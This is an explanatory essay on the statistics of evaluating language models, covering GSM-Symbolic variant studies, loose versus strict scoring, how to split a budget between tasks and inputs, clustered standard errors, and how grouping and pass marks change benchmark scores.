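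But the variants can be less varied than they look. The two speeds in this template always add up to 30, so a model that ignored Beth and multiplied Alicia's speed by 1.5 would get every variant right. In another template, the problem is to find the angle between two lines, and the answer is always 45 degrees whatever the slopes. A model that had memorised "45" from the original would get all of those variants right.

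A model may also do worse on variants because the new numbers make the sums harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) similarly notes that changing the numbers tests memorisation but also changes the problem's mathematical constraints.

### The original claim about GSM-Symbolic

The best-known set of templates comes from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 of its test problems, replaced names and numbers with variables, and generated 50 variants of each. They added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring divisions to come out whole. They checked ten variants per template by hand, and looked again at any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

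The researchers tested 25 models and treated the 5,000 variants as 50 versions of a 100-question exam. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the 50 variant scores, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it more. The researchers suspected that some models had seen the original questions in training. They also hypothesised more broadly that current language models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate solutions from their training data.

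Even in 2024, the strongest models' results gave this conclusion little support. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the variants, and OpenAI's o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. The larger drops were mostly in small open models, such as Microsoft's Phi-2, which fell from 53.0% to 41.4%.

The statistical test was also questionable because it compared the 50 variant scores with the original score as if the original score were exact, although it came from only 100 questions. Critics proposed a test that allows for the uncertainty in both scores. In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under that test, but they don't think extensive testing adds much to their main point.

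### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the benchmark on 20 of the 25 models. All 20 are open models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. For each one, the researchers fitted this equation to its right and wrong answers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × V + uⱼ

Here p is the chance of a right answer, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and uⱼ adjusts for how hard template j is. The number b₁ measures how much the odds of a right answer differ between variants and originals. Without uⱼ, the calculation would treat 50 variants of one problem as 50 unrelated questions. To measure the uncertainty in b₁, the researchers redrew the set of templates at random 2,000 times and refitted the equation each time.

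Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Eight of the drops were significant at the 5% level when each model was tested separately.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Change | p-value | p-value corrected for 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | −20.3 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | −8.5 | 0.025 | 0.43 |
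| Gemma 7B, chat version | 31.0% | 22.8% | −8.2 | 0.043 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | −7.9 | 0.024 | 0.43 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | −7.6 | 0.013 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | −7.6 | 0.026 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | −7.0 | 0.030 | 0.44 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | −6.9 | 0.042 | 0.59 |

The last column corrects for running 20 tests at the 5% level, which would produce about one false alarm on average even if no model had really changed. After this correction, only Phi-2's drop remains significant.

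The other models may still have been affected. With only 100 originals, the test can easily miss a real drop of five points. It would be very unlikely for 19 of 20 models to score lower by chance if their results were independent, but they aren't, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happen to be a little easier than their variants, every model will appear to get worse.

Some figures also changed in the rerun. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported a drop of 24.4 points for Gemma 7B, but Długosz and colleagues found a drop of 0.3. The original results give Gemma 7B and its chat version the same variant score, so one of the two may be a copying error.

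### What explains the drops

Długosz and colleagues first looked at the size of the numbers. The variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers didn't increase significantly. To measure the difference, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. A question with the numbers 15 and 21 scores about 2.5, and one with 150 and 210 scores about 4.5.

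Adding this measure to the equation made the variant effect non-significant in four of the eight models. Harder arithmetic may account for much of the drop in those four. The evidence is only suggestive, because several of the drops were already close to the threshold for significance and a small change could make them non-significant.

The researchers then changed the worked examples in the prompt. Two new formats presented the solutions in reworded or more structured language, and two presented them as short Python programs, so that the computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2 still scored significantly lower on the variants with both language formats, but not with either code format. With the simpler code format, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. Evidently, it could set up most of these variants correctly but had been making arithmetic mistakes.

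For five of the eight models, none of the four new formats produced a significant drop. For Llama 3 8B, this means little in the two language formats, because the model often gave no answer and its accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to about 20%. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were less affected by large numbers, and the researchers could find no explanation for their drops except patterns learned from training data. Memorisation is therefore the leading explanation for only two of the 20 models.

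These models are all small and old. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, running each at least five times per problem. It used the GSM-Symbolic variants, problems with a rewritten story but the same numbers and answer, and problems with both kinds of change.

| Model | Drop on GSM-Symbolic | Drop with a new story | Drop with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 1.3 points | 2.6 | 7.6 |
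| GPT-5.1, minimal reasoning | 2.2 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| o3 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| Average of 14 model settings | 2.4 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The first column suggests that new names and numbers have little effect on models from 2025. The other two columns are harder to interpret because of how the researchers chose the rewritten problems. They tried each one on three other models. If all three agreed, they kept the problem only if its wording was moderately similar to the original. Problems on which models disagree are therefore overrepresented in the rewritten sets. Under the strictest version of this filter, the average relative drop on the combined sets reached about 28%. Part of the drop comes from selection, so these figures don't show how often a model would fail on an ordinary rewritten problem.

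### Loose and strict scores

A tester who has several variants of each problem can average over them or require the model to get them all right. Yao and colleagues did both for three contests: AMC23, from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, and AIME24 and AIME25, from the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They made up to five variants of each problem and collected repeated answers to each variant. To score a problem, they drew one stored answer per variant at random, and repeated this many times. If pₖ is the share of right answers to variant k, the scores for a problem with five variants come to

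loose = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 5

strict = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

They then averaged each score over all the problems in a contest. The loose score is a form of average accuracy, and the strict score is a whole-task score with a pass mark of 100%.

The headline figures use the strict score. For six models with 7 billion parameters, it was on average 47.9% lower than the ordinary score on AMC23, 58.8% lower on AIME24 and 72.9% lower on AIME25. These are relative drops, so a fall from 40 to 20 counts as 50%. The loose score for the same models was only about 15%, 16% and 14% lower than the ordinary score.

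Most of the headline drop therefore comes from requiring five right answers instead of one. A model would also lose points if it had to answer the original problem correctly five times in a row. Yao and colleagues attribute the strict drop to contamination and inconsistent reasoning, but they don't report scores for repeated attempts at the original problem, which would show how much of the drop comes from the variants.

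Random mistakes alone can produce a large gap between the two scores. Suppose a model knows the rule for every problem but makes a random mistake in 5% of its answers. Its loose score is 95% and its strict score is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, a gap of about 18 points.

We can work backwards from the published scores to see how many slips they would require. Assume that a model can solve a share s of the problems, makes random mistakes on them at a rate e, and always fails the rest. Then

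loose = s × (1 − e) and strict = s × (1 − e)⁵

so (1 − e)⁴ = strict / loose. The last column below gives the value of e.

| Model | Contest | Original | Loose | Strict | Mistake rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | AIME25 | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME25 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 | 5% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME25 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 21.2 | 10% |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | AIME25 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 17.1 | 13% |
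| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AMC23 | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 46% |

A model that could solve about 90% of the AIME25 problems, but slipped on 3% of its attempts at them, would match both of o4-mini-high's variant scores. Slips at that rate are a plausible explanation for the gap. They are a less plausible one for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which would have to get nearly half its answers wrong on problems it could supposedly solve. The calculation is rough, since not every problem had five variants. It also can't prove that o4-mini-high's mistakes were random, because consistent failures on a few particular variants could produce the same two scores.

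Random slips also can't explain why o4-mini-high fell from 93.4 on the originals to 87.0 on the loose score, because slips should be equally common on originals and variants. The 6.4-point drop must have another cause, such as harder numbers, memorised originals, faulty variants or chance.

### Problems broken and problems fixed

A net drop also hides changes in the other direction. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) compared three ways of having Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, answer 1,000 pairs of GSM-Symbolic questions. Each pair consists of an original question and one of its variants. A pair is labelled "broke" if the model gets the original right and the variant wrong, "fixed" if the reverse happens, and "stayed" if both answers are right or both are wrong.

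| Method | Original | Variant | Broke | Fixed | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 | 977 |
| Writing one program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 | 955 |
| Writing code step by step | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 | 964 |

Reasoning in words and coding step by step had almost the same net drop (1.3 and 1.4 points), but 23 answers changed with the first method and 36 with the second. The difference among the three methods wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.096).

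If every change were a random slip, it would be equally likely to break a pair or fix one. With reasoning in words, the model broke 18 pairs and fixed 5, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. But that figure assumes the 1,000 pairs are independent, and they came from only 100 originals, with about ten pairs sharing each one.

Kutakh's examples show how much this matters. One problem asks how long a man spends writing to his pen pals, and the right answer is 3 hours. When coding step by step, the model answered 6 all eight times it was given the original, but got five of the eight variants right, so this problem alone supplied five of the method's 11 "fixed" pairs. On another problem, both coding methods failed on 9 of 11 variants after solving the original almost every time, while reasoning in words failed on only two. Random mistakes would be spread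 more evenly across the problems.

Even a correct answer to a variant may not show that the model can generalise. Kutakh notes that GSM-Symbolic came out before Claude Haiku 4.5's training cutoff, so the model may have seen the variants as well as the originals.

### When the variant is at fault

In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) changed the wording of a problem instead of its numbers. They took true theorems from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, and had GPT-4o reword each in up to eight ways, such as changing the notation or replacing a term with its definition. They then asked nine models whether each statement was true. On the first 50 theorems, the failure rate was highest, at 22.2%, for rewordings that changed a logical connective.

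Two people then checked 30 rewordings, 15 of them of this kind, and found that 7 of the 15 were faulty. GPT-4o had turned one-way statements into two-way ones. For example, a number divides a + b if it divides both a and b. Changing "if" to "exactly when" adds the false claim that any number dividing a + b must divide both a and b (3 divides 1 + 2 but neither 1 nor 2). The answer key marked models wrong for correctly calling the reworded theorem false. Removing the seven faulty items cut the failure rate to about 11%, so those items accounted for half of the apparent weakness.

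Thomas and Thomas found that comparing models can point to such errors for less than $10. They flag a rewording if at least six of the nine models get it wrong after getting the original right. A similar rule flagged 4 faulty items in 129 groups from MathCheck, a published benchmark, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second to fourth among four models. But a flag only shows that an item is hard for many models, so a tester who deletes flagged items without reading them will also remove evidence of any weakness that all the models share.

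The study also measured the share of theorems for which a model got every wording right. This ranged from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82% for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, a far wider spread than in their accuracy. Shuffling each model's right and wrong answers among the items widened the spread from 32 points to 40, so most of the difference between models came from ordinary errors compounding over several wordings. But the real scores were on average about nine points higher than the shuffled ones, because errors clustered on particular theorems.

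### Evidence that separates the explanations

The four explanations lead to different predictions, which a tester can check.

| Explanation | Same variant, run again | Typical wrong answer | After an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Usually fails again | Repeats the same mistaken step | Failure remains |
| Memorised answer | Usually fails again | The original problem's answer | Failure remains |
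| Slip | Usually succeeds | Varies from run to run | Failure remains, but rarely recurs |
| Faulty variant | Usually "fails" again | Often a right answer that the key rejects | Failure disappears |

Repeated runs are the best test for slips. Suppose one model gets each of five variants right in 80% of runs, and another always solves four of them and always fails the fifth. Both have a loose score of 80%. If the tester takes the most common answer from nine runs of each variant, the first model will get all five right about 90% of the time, while the second will still fail the fifth.

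Thomas and Thomas did something similar with eight runs per item and some randomness in the model's choice of words. Among theorems that a model got right in the original wording, they counted a failure as systematic if the model got a rewording right in at most a quarter of its runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a systematic failure on 35.4% of these theorems and a failure of any kind on 37.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 10.6% and 12.8%. So slips explained little of the inconsistency. But these models could output only about a word, so they couldn't reason before answering, and a model that can reason might fail much less often.

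Singh and colleagues report that some models repeated identical mistakes with randomness turned off, and they take this as evidence that the mistakes weren't just noise. But a model run that way will tend to repeat any mistake, including one it would make only half the time under ordinary settings.

Memorisation requires a different test. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compares two kinds of edit. If a small edit changes the right answer, a model that relies on memory may still give the old one, while a model that reasons should change its answer. If an edit changes only the wording, a model that reasons should give the same answer as before. Singh and colleagues came across a case of the first kind by accident. Some of their rewritten problems had new numbers, but the answer key still had the original answers. Models sometimes gave these answers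 and were marked right, although the answers no longer followed from the questions.

Problems published after a model's training can't have been memorised from the original source. Singh and colleagues found that rewriting problems lowered scores by about 5% on problems from BIG-Bench Hard (released in 2022), hardly at all on LogicBench (2024), and not at all on NLR-BIRD (November 2025). The pattern fits memorisation, but the three sets test very different skills, from ordering events to describing tables in words. Comparing successive years of one contest would be fairer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, released in 2024, can't have memorised AIME25, and its score still fell from 4.8% to 3.2% on the variants. That drop is about half a problem out of 30, too little to support any conclusion.

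Auditors have to solve each problem as well as check that it reads well. Two reviewers approved each problem in Singh and colleagues' published sets. Yet in one of the paper's examples of a harder variant, a shopper "spent $1100" and got 1% of her money back as change. The intended answer treats $1,100 as all the money she had. A model that takes "spent" literally gets a different answer, which a tester could easily mistake for poor reasoning.

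Wrong answers are often the most informative evidence. Mirzadeh and colleagues also wrote problems with an irrelevant detail added. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Two models making the same mistake on one problem isn't enough to show that either lacks the rule for ignoring irrelevant details, but it would be fair to say so of a model that made this mistake on many such problems.

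Kutakh's three methods also agreed on a supposedly wrong answer. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long and 17 flowers that each grow 12 inches wide, wants 1.5 feet between plants, and can buy more at $6 each. The key gives a cost of $342, but all three methods consistently gave about $162. Kutakh suggests that the model misunderstood the problem, but allows that the problem may be ambiguous. The key's figure comes from dividing 111 by 1.5, which ignores the width of the flowers. Allowing 2.5 feet for each flower and its gap gives 44 plants and a cost of $162. Strictly, 45 plants fit, because the last one needs no gap after it. That is one more than in the model's answer and 29 fewer than in the key's, and it makes the cost $168.

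## How many tasks, and how many inputs for each

A tester who can collect 1,000 labelled pairs could use 200 tasks with 5 inputs each, or 50 tasks with 20 inputs each. Using more tasks usually gives a more precise estimate of average accuracy. But 5 inputs are too few to judge whether a model has reached a pass mark on any one task, so a plan chosen for average accuracy can be a poor one for measuring C@90.

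### Two sources of error in an average

Average accuracy on a test is an estimate of how often the model would be right on further tasks and inputs of the same kind. The tester may have picked unusually easy or hard tasks, or unusually easy or hard inputs within them. With M tasks and n inputs per task, all drawn at random, the variance of the average is

variance = B/M + W/(M × n)

B is the between-task variance, or how much the model's true accuracy differs from task to task. W is the within-task variance, or how much single answers vary around their task's true accuracy. A task with true accuracy p has a within-task variance of p(1 − p), and W is the mean of p(1 − p) over all tasks. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the test result and the true average.

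Suppose a model's true accuracy is 100% on half of all tasks and 60% on the other half. Its average is 80%, and every task lies 20 points from that average, so B is 0.2², or 0.04. W is the average of 0 for the 100% tasks and 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, for the 60% tasks, which is 0.12.

Adding inputs to existing tasks reduces only the W term, while adding tasks reduces both. If a pair takes the same resources whether or not its task is new, the best plan is therefore one input per task. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) likewise recommends running a coding agent once on each new variant.

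A new task usually costs more than a new input, though, because someone has to write the description and work out how to find suitable inputs. Let a be the cost of a new task and b the cost of each input. A budget C then pays for M = C / (a + bn) tasks, and the variance becomes

variance = (B + W/n) × (a + bn) / C

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, of which only Bbn and Wa/n depend on n. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

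best n = √((a/b) × (W/B))

In *Realized versus Population Reliability*, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) derive this formula for repeated runs of the same prompt. With the variances above, if a new task uses ten times as much of the budget as a new input, the best n is √(10 × 3), or about 5.5. The table applies the formula to a budget of 3,000 units, of which each input uses 1 and each new task uses 10.

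| Inputs per task | Tasks | Pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 150 | 1,500 | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2.9 points |

The plan with the most pairs is the least precise. Near the best number of inputs per task, however, the exact number hardly matters. Using ten raises the standard error by only 4%, so a rough estimate of the variances is good enough. To get one, a tester needs a small pilot with at least two inputs per task, because one answer per task isn't enough to separate B from W.

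### Tests of the rule on real models

Recent work supports putting breadth first, though most of it concerns questions and repeated answers rather than tasks and inputs. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) compared two ways for a model to search the web before answering a question. It measured the difference between the two under three plans, each using about 34 million tokens.

| Questions | Search runs per question | Answers per search run | Standard error (F1 points) |
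|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The plan with 446 questions gave the most precision per token, but it was not clearly better than the 174-question plan once cost was measured in money. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which makes repeated answers to the same question cheap, and the larger plan also needed more than twice as many web searches. The formula predicts this result when a new question becomes expensive relative to a repeat.

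*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits a budget for the MMLU exam among questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the paper's procedure adds questions first and adds new wordings only when the questions run out.

Repeating some tasks still helps show how precise a score is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tester who wants the average result of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task would agree, one run per task gives the exact average, but the tester can't know that they would. The researchers therefore run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, and use the number of disagreements to set the width of the confidence interval. With 1,100 outputs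 on the benchmark LiveCodeBench, this gave narrower intervals on average than random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The method estimates the average for a fixed list of tasks, so a tester who wants to generalise to new tasks also has to allow for chance in which tasks are on the list.

### What clustering costs

The two variances also determine the within-task correlation, often written ρ:

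ρ = B / (B + W)

In the example, ρ is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25. The number of independent answers that would give the same precision as N clustered ones is

N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 20 inputs per task, 1,000 pairs are worth 1,000/5.75, or about 174 independent answers, compared with 500 if there are 5 inputs per task. However many inputs a tester adds, a task can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent answers, which is 4 here, so fifty tasks can't be worth more than 200.

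A tester who overlooks this will report too small an error. For 1,000 independent answers with an average of 80%, the standard error is 1.3 points. For 50 tasks with 20 inputs each, it is 3.0 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that corrects for this directly from the results:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

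SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s̄ is the average. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers, i and j, within the same cluster. The product of their differences from s̄ is positive when both answers are right or both are wrong, which increases the error, and negative when only one is right. If the answers in a cluster are unrelated, these products tend to cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes the calculation.

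Miller compared the two errors on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. The last column below gives the correlation that would produce Miller's figures if all clusters were the same size, and is not from the paper.

| Benchmark | What a cluster shares | Questions per cluster | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage | 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | A problem, in ten languages | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.3 |
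| RACE-H | A passage | 3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.1 |

The correlations from DROP and RACE-H may not carry over to a whole-task test, because each of their clusters has many questions about one passage, while a whole-task test has many passages for one question. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe found correlations of 0.44 and 0.48 when Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the same mathematics problems repeatedly. They scored each answer on whether it matched the model's most common answer in a pilot, not on whether it was correct. Different inputs for one task will probably be less alike than repeats of a single prompt, so 0.25 is a plausible value for planning, though it would be better to measure the correlation in a pilot.

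Clustering also makes it harder to tell two models apart. In one of Miller's examples, a tester needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. If the differences between the models' scores were correlated at 0.25 within each task, a test with 20 inputs per task would need about 5,570 inputs in total, or 279 tasks.

Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests with known true accuracies. Even with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. On small clustered tests, intervals based on clustered standard errors were also too narrow. Bowyer et al. recommend Bayesian methods, which can model each task's accuracy separately.

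### How FLEX and TREC chose

Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021), in *FLEX*, worked out in advance how many tasks to use and how many inputs to give each in a benchmark of few-shot learning. In each test, called an episode, a model sees zero to five labelled examples of each category and then sorts new texts into those categories. An episode corresponds to a task here. The model needed fresh training for each episode that had examples, which took over 95 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), while each test text took about a tenth of a second.

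The researchers tried budgets from 24 to 84 GPU-hours and between 5 and 150 episodes, with as many texts per episode as each budget allowed. They ran 1,000 simulations for every combination. In each simulation, they set an overall accuracy and drew each episode's own accuracy from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. They then simulated right and wrong answers, calculated a 95% confidence interval and checked whether it contained the overall accuracy they had set. They repeated this for overall accuracies from 30% to 95%.

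At every budget, the researchers needed more than 60 episodes for the intervals to contain the true accuracy between 94% and 96% of the time. Several earlier studies had used 1, 5 or 10 episodes. The smallest budget whose best plan achieved this coverage was 36 GPU-hours. Raising the budget to 48 GPU-hours narrowed the interval by 13%. The next two 12-hour increases narrowed it by 9% and 7%, and later ones by less. The researchers chose 90 episodes with about 470 texts each, using 48 GPU-hours.

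With FLEX's costs and assumed spread, the formula gives roughly 200 texts per episode for a model with 80% accuracy, rather than 470. The standard error at 470 is only about 5% higher, because the curve is so flat. The assumed spread matters more. Bragg and colleagues assumed a spread of 5 points without measuring it, and if episodes differed by 20 points, as tasks do in the example above, the best number of texts would fall to about 50.

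The organisers of a track at TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US standards institute NIST, faced a similar choice about how to use human judges' time. Systems answered questions in cited sentences, and judges decided whether the cited passages supported each sentence. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) explain in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that a sentence could have up to 20 citations, far too many to check for every system. The organisers could have judges check either several citations per sentence on fewer topics or one citation per sentence on more topics.

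To cover more topics, the judges checked only the first citation of each sentence. They completed about 11,000 judgements on 36 topics, for 45 submissions. If every sentence had had five citations, checking them all with the same effort would have covered only about seven topics. But the first citation isn't a random one, so a system that puts its best source first and pads the list with irrelevant ones would look better than it is, and adding topics wouldn't correct that.

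### Why a pass mark needs more inputs

C@90 turns each task's score into a pass or a fail, and with few inputs many of those decisions are wrong. The table gives the chance that a task passes the 90% mark when the model's true accuracy on it is 80%, 85% or 95%, assuming that the score is accuracy and the inputs are random. Only tasks at 95% should pass.

| Inputs | Right answers needed | True accuracy 80% | True accuracy 85% | True accuracy 95% |
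|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 33% | 44% | 77% |
| 10 | 9 | 38% | 54% | 91% |
| 20 | 18 | 21% | 40% | 92% |
| 50 | 45 | 5% | 22% | 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 0.6% | 10% | 99% |

With 20 inputs per task, as in ZEST, a model that is right 80% of the time still passes one task in five. Going from 5 inputs to 10 makes wrong passes more common, because a model must get all 5 right but can miss one of 10. *Test Length and Accuracy of Pass/Fail Decisions in CRM* (De Gruijter, 1985) describes the same irregularity in school tests. On a 12-question test with a pass mark of 10, a pupil whose true level is 65% wrongly passes 15% of the time, and a pupil at 85% wrongly fails 26% of the time. If the teacher adds a thirteenth question and keeps the pass mark at 10, those figures become 28% and 12%. A tester should therefore calculate both error rates for the exact number of inputs planned.

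These errors don't cancel out as the number of tasks grows. When accuracy is averaged over tasks, a lucky score on one task tends to offset an unlucky score on another, so five inputs per task are enough if there are plenty of tasks. But a model whose true accuracy is 80% on every task should have a C@90 of 0%, and with five inputs per task it will score about 33%, whether the test has 100 tasks or 10,000.

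The size of this bias depends on how many tasks lie near the mark. The model with 100% on half of its tasks and 60% on the rest has a true C@90 of 50%. It would score 54% on average with five inputs per task, and almost exactly 50% with 20. For this model, the money would be better spent on more tasks than on more inputs. The budget of 3,000 buys only 50 tasks at 50 inputs each, which gives C@90 a standard error of about 7 points, compared with about 3.5 points for 200 tasks.

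School districts faced a two-level problem of this kind when they tried to determine whether a pupil had mastered at least 80% of a long list of skills. In *An Approach to Measuring the Achievement or Proficiency of an Examinee* (1980), Wilcox calculated how many randomly chosen skills a test would need to include. The test had to classify any pupil who had mastered at most 70% or at least 90% of the skills correctly at least 90% of the time. For pupils between those levels, either classification was acceptable.

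If one question always revealed whether a pupil had a skill, 29 skills would be enough. Wilcox then allowed for pupils who guess correctly between 15% and 30% of the time, and for pupils who have the skill but slip up to 10% of the time. With one question per skill, the test would need about 2,621 skills. With three questions per skill, two of which the pupil had to get right, it would need 219 skills, or 657 questions, which is about three-quarters fewer questions. But for estimating average accuracy, repetition only makes the estimate worse when adding a new task takes no more work than adding an input to an existing one.

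Very strict pass marks need far more inputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers safety tests that a model passes only if it produces no harmful output. A model that produces harmful output on one in every 1,000 prompts would pass a 313-prompt test 73% of the time. Reducing that pass rate to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

A tester can save money by giving some tasks more inputs than others. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a two-step procedure for estimating average scores. The tester first tries every question a few times, then divides the remaining budget in proportion to how much the results on each question varied. Applied to tasks, this would give a task with 60% accuracy about 3.5 times as many inputs as one with 98%. But the first few inputs can underestimate the variation. If a model gets all five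 of its first inputs on a task right, the measured variation is zero and the task receives no more, though a task with a true accuracy of 80% would produce that result about a third of the time.

For C@90, the extra inputs should go to tasks near the 90% mark instead. A model that gets 10 of its first 20 inputs right is almost certainly below 90%, and more inputs won't change the result. If it gets 17 or 18 right, more inputs could easily change the result. The tester has to extend tasks on both sides of the mark, because retesting only the narrow failures would turn some of them into passes and leave every lucky pass in place. Some tasks will remain undecided however many inputs the tester adds. A task on which the model's true accuracy is exactly 90% passes 68% of the time with 20 inputs and still passes 58% of the time with 100.

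## What to group, where to set the pass mark, and what wrong labels do

C@T groups all the inputs for one task description and scores the group as a whole. A tester could instead group the answers that one input gets under many descriptions, the answers to many wordings of one question, or repeated runs of one prompt. The choice of grouping can change the score a great deal even when the answers stay the same.

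Suppose a model applies four content policies to 20 posts and gets 8 of its 80 answers wrong. Its average accuracy is 90%, but the other two scores depend on which answers are wrong.

| Where the 8 mistakes fall | Average accuracy | Posts right under all four policies | Policies passed at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On two posts, under every policy | 90% | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 4 |
| On eight posts, two under each policy | 90% | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 4 |
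| On eight posts, all under one policy | 90% | 12 of 20 (60%) | 3 of 4 |

Someone who wants to know whether the model can apply a policy they wrote needs the last column. Someone who runs a website may care more about the score for posts, because one wrong label can get a harmless post removed.

### Many policies for one input

OpenAI grouped by input when it tested gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that read a policy and use it to label text. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), each prompt contained several policies, and a model got credit for an input only if it chose the right label under every policy.

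Safety Reasoner, a model OpenAI uses internally, scored highest, getting 52.2% of inputs right under every policy. The larger general model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. The table compares gpt-oss-safeguard with gpt-oss, the open models OpenAI made it from.

| Inputs right under every policy | Larger version (120b) | Smaller version (20b) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 46.3% | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss | 32.5% | 32.1% |

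These low scores are hard to interpret because the section that reports them doesn't give the number of policies in each prompt. If a model labels an input correctly with probability p under each of k policies, and its mistakes are independent, its score is pᵏ. A score of 46.3% would then require an accuracy of 68% per policy with two policies, 86% with five and 93% with ten. The 20-point gap between the best and worst models would shrink to about 4 points per policy with ten policies. Mistakes probably cluster on difficult inputs, though, which would make the true accuracy per policy lower than these figures.

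Because the score groups by input, it also can't identify a policy that a model misreads. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the policy instead. A platform therefore needs a score for each policy to decide whether the text is enough or whether to train a classifier.

### Many wordings of one question

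Rewording a question should not change its answer, so a tester can group the wordings and require the model to answer all of them correctly. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models this way on four benchmarks, with the randomness in the models' answers switched off. The table gives their results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Benchmark | Original wording | Average over wordings | Most common answer | All wordings right |
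|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 25.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 75.1% | 58.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 84.6% |

On GSM8K, the most common answer across a question's wordings was right almost as often as the answer to the original wording. GPT-4.1 could evidently solve most of these problems but failed on particular wordings. The last column also depends on how many wordings each question has, since each one is another chance to fail, so comparing it between benchmarks can be misleading.

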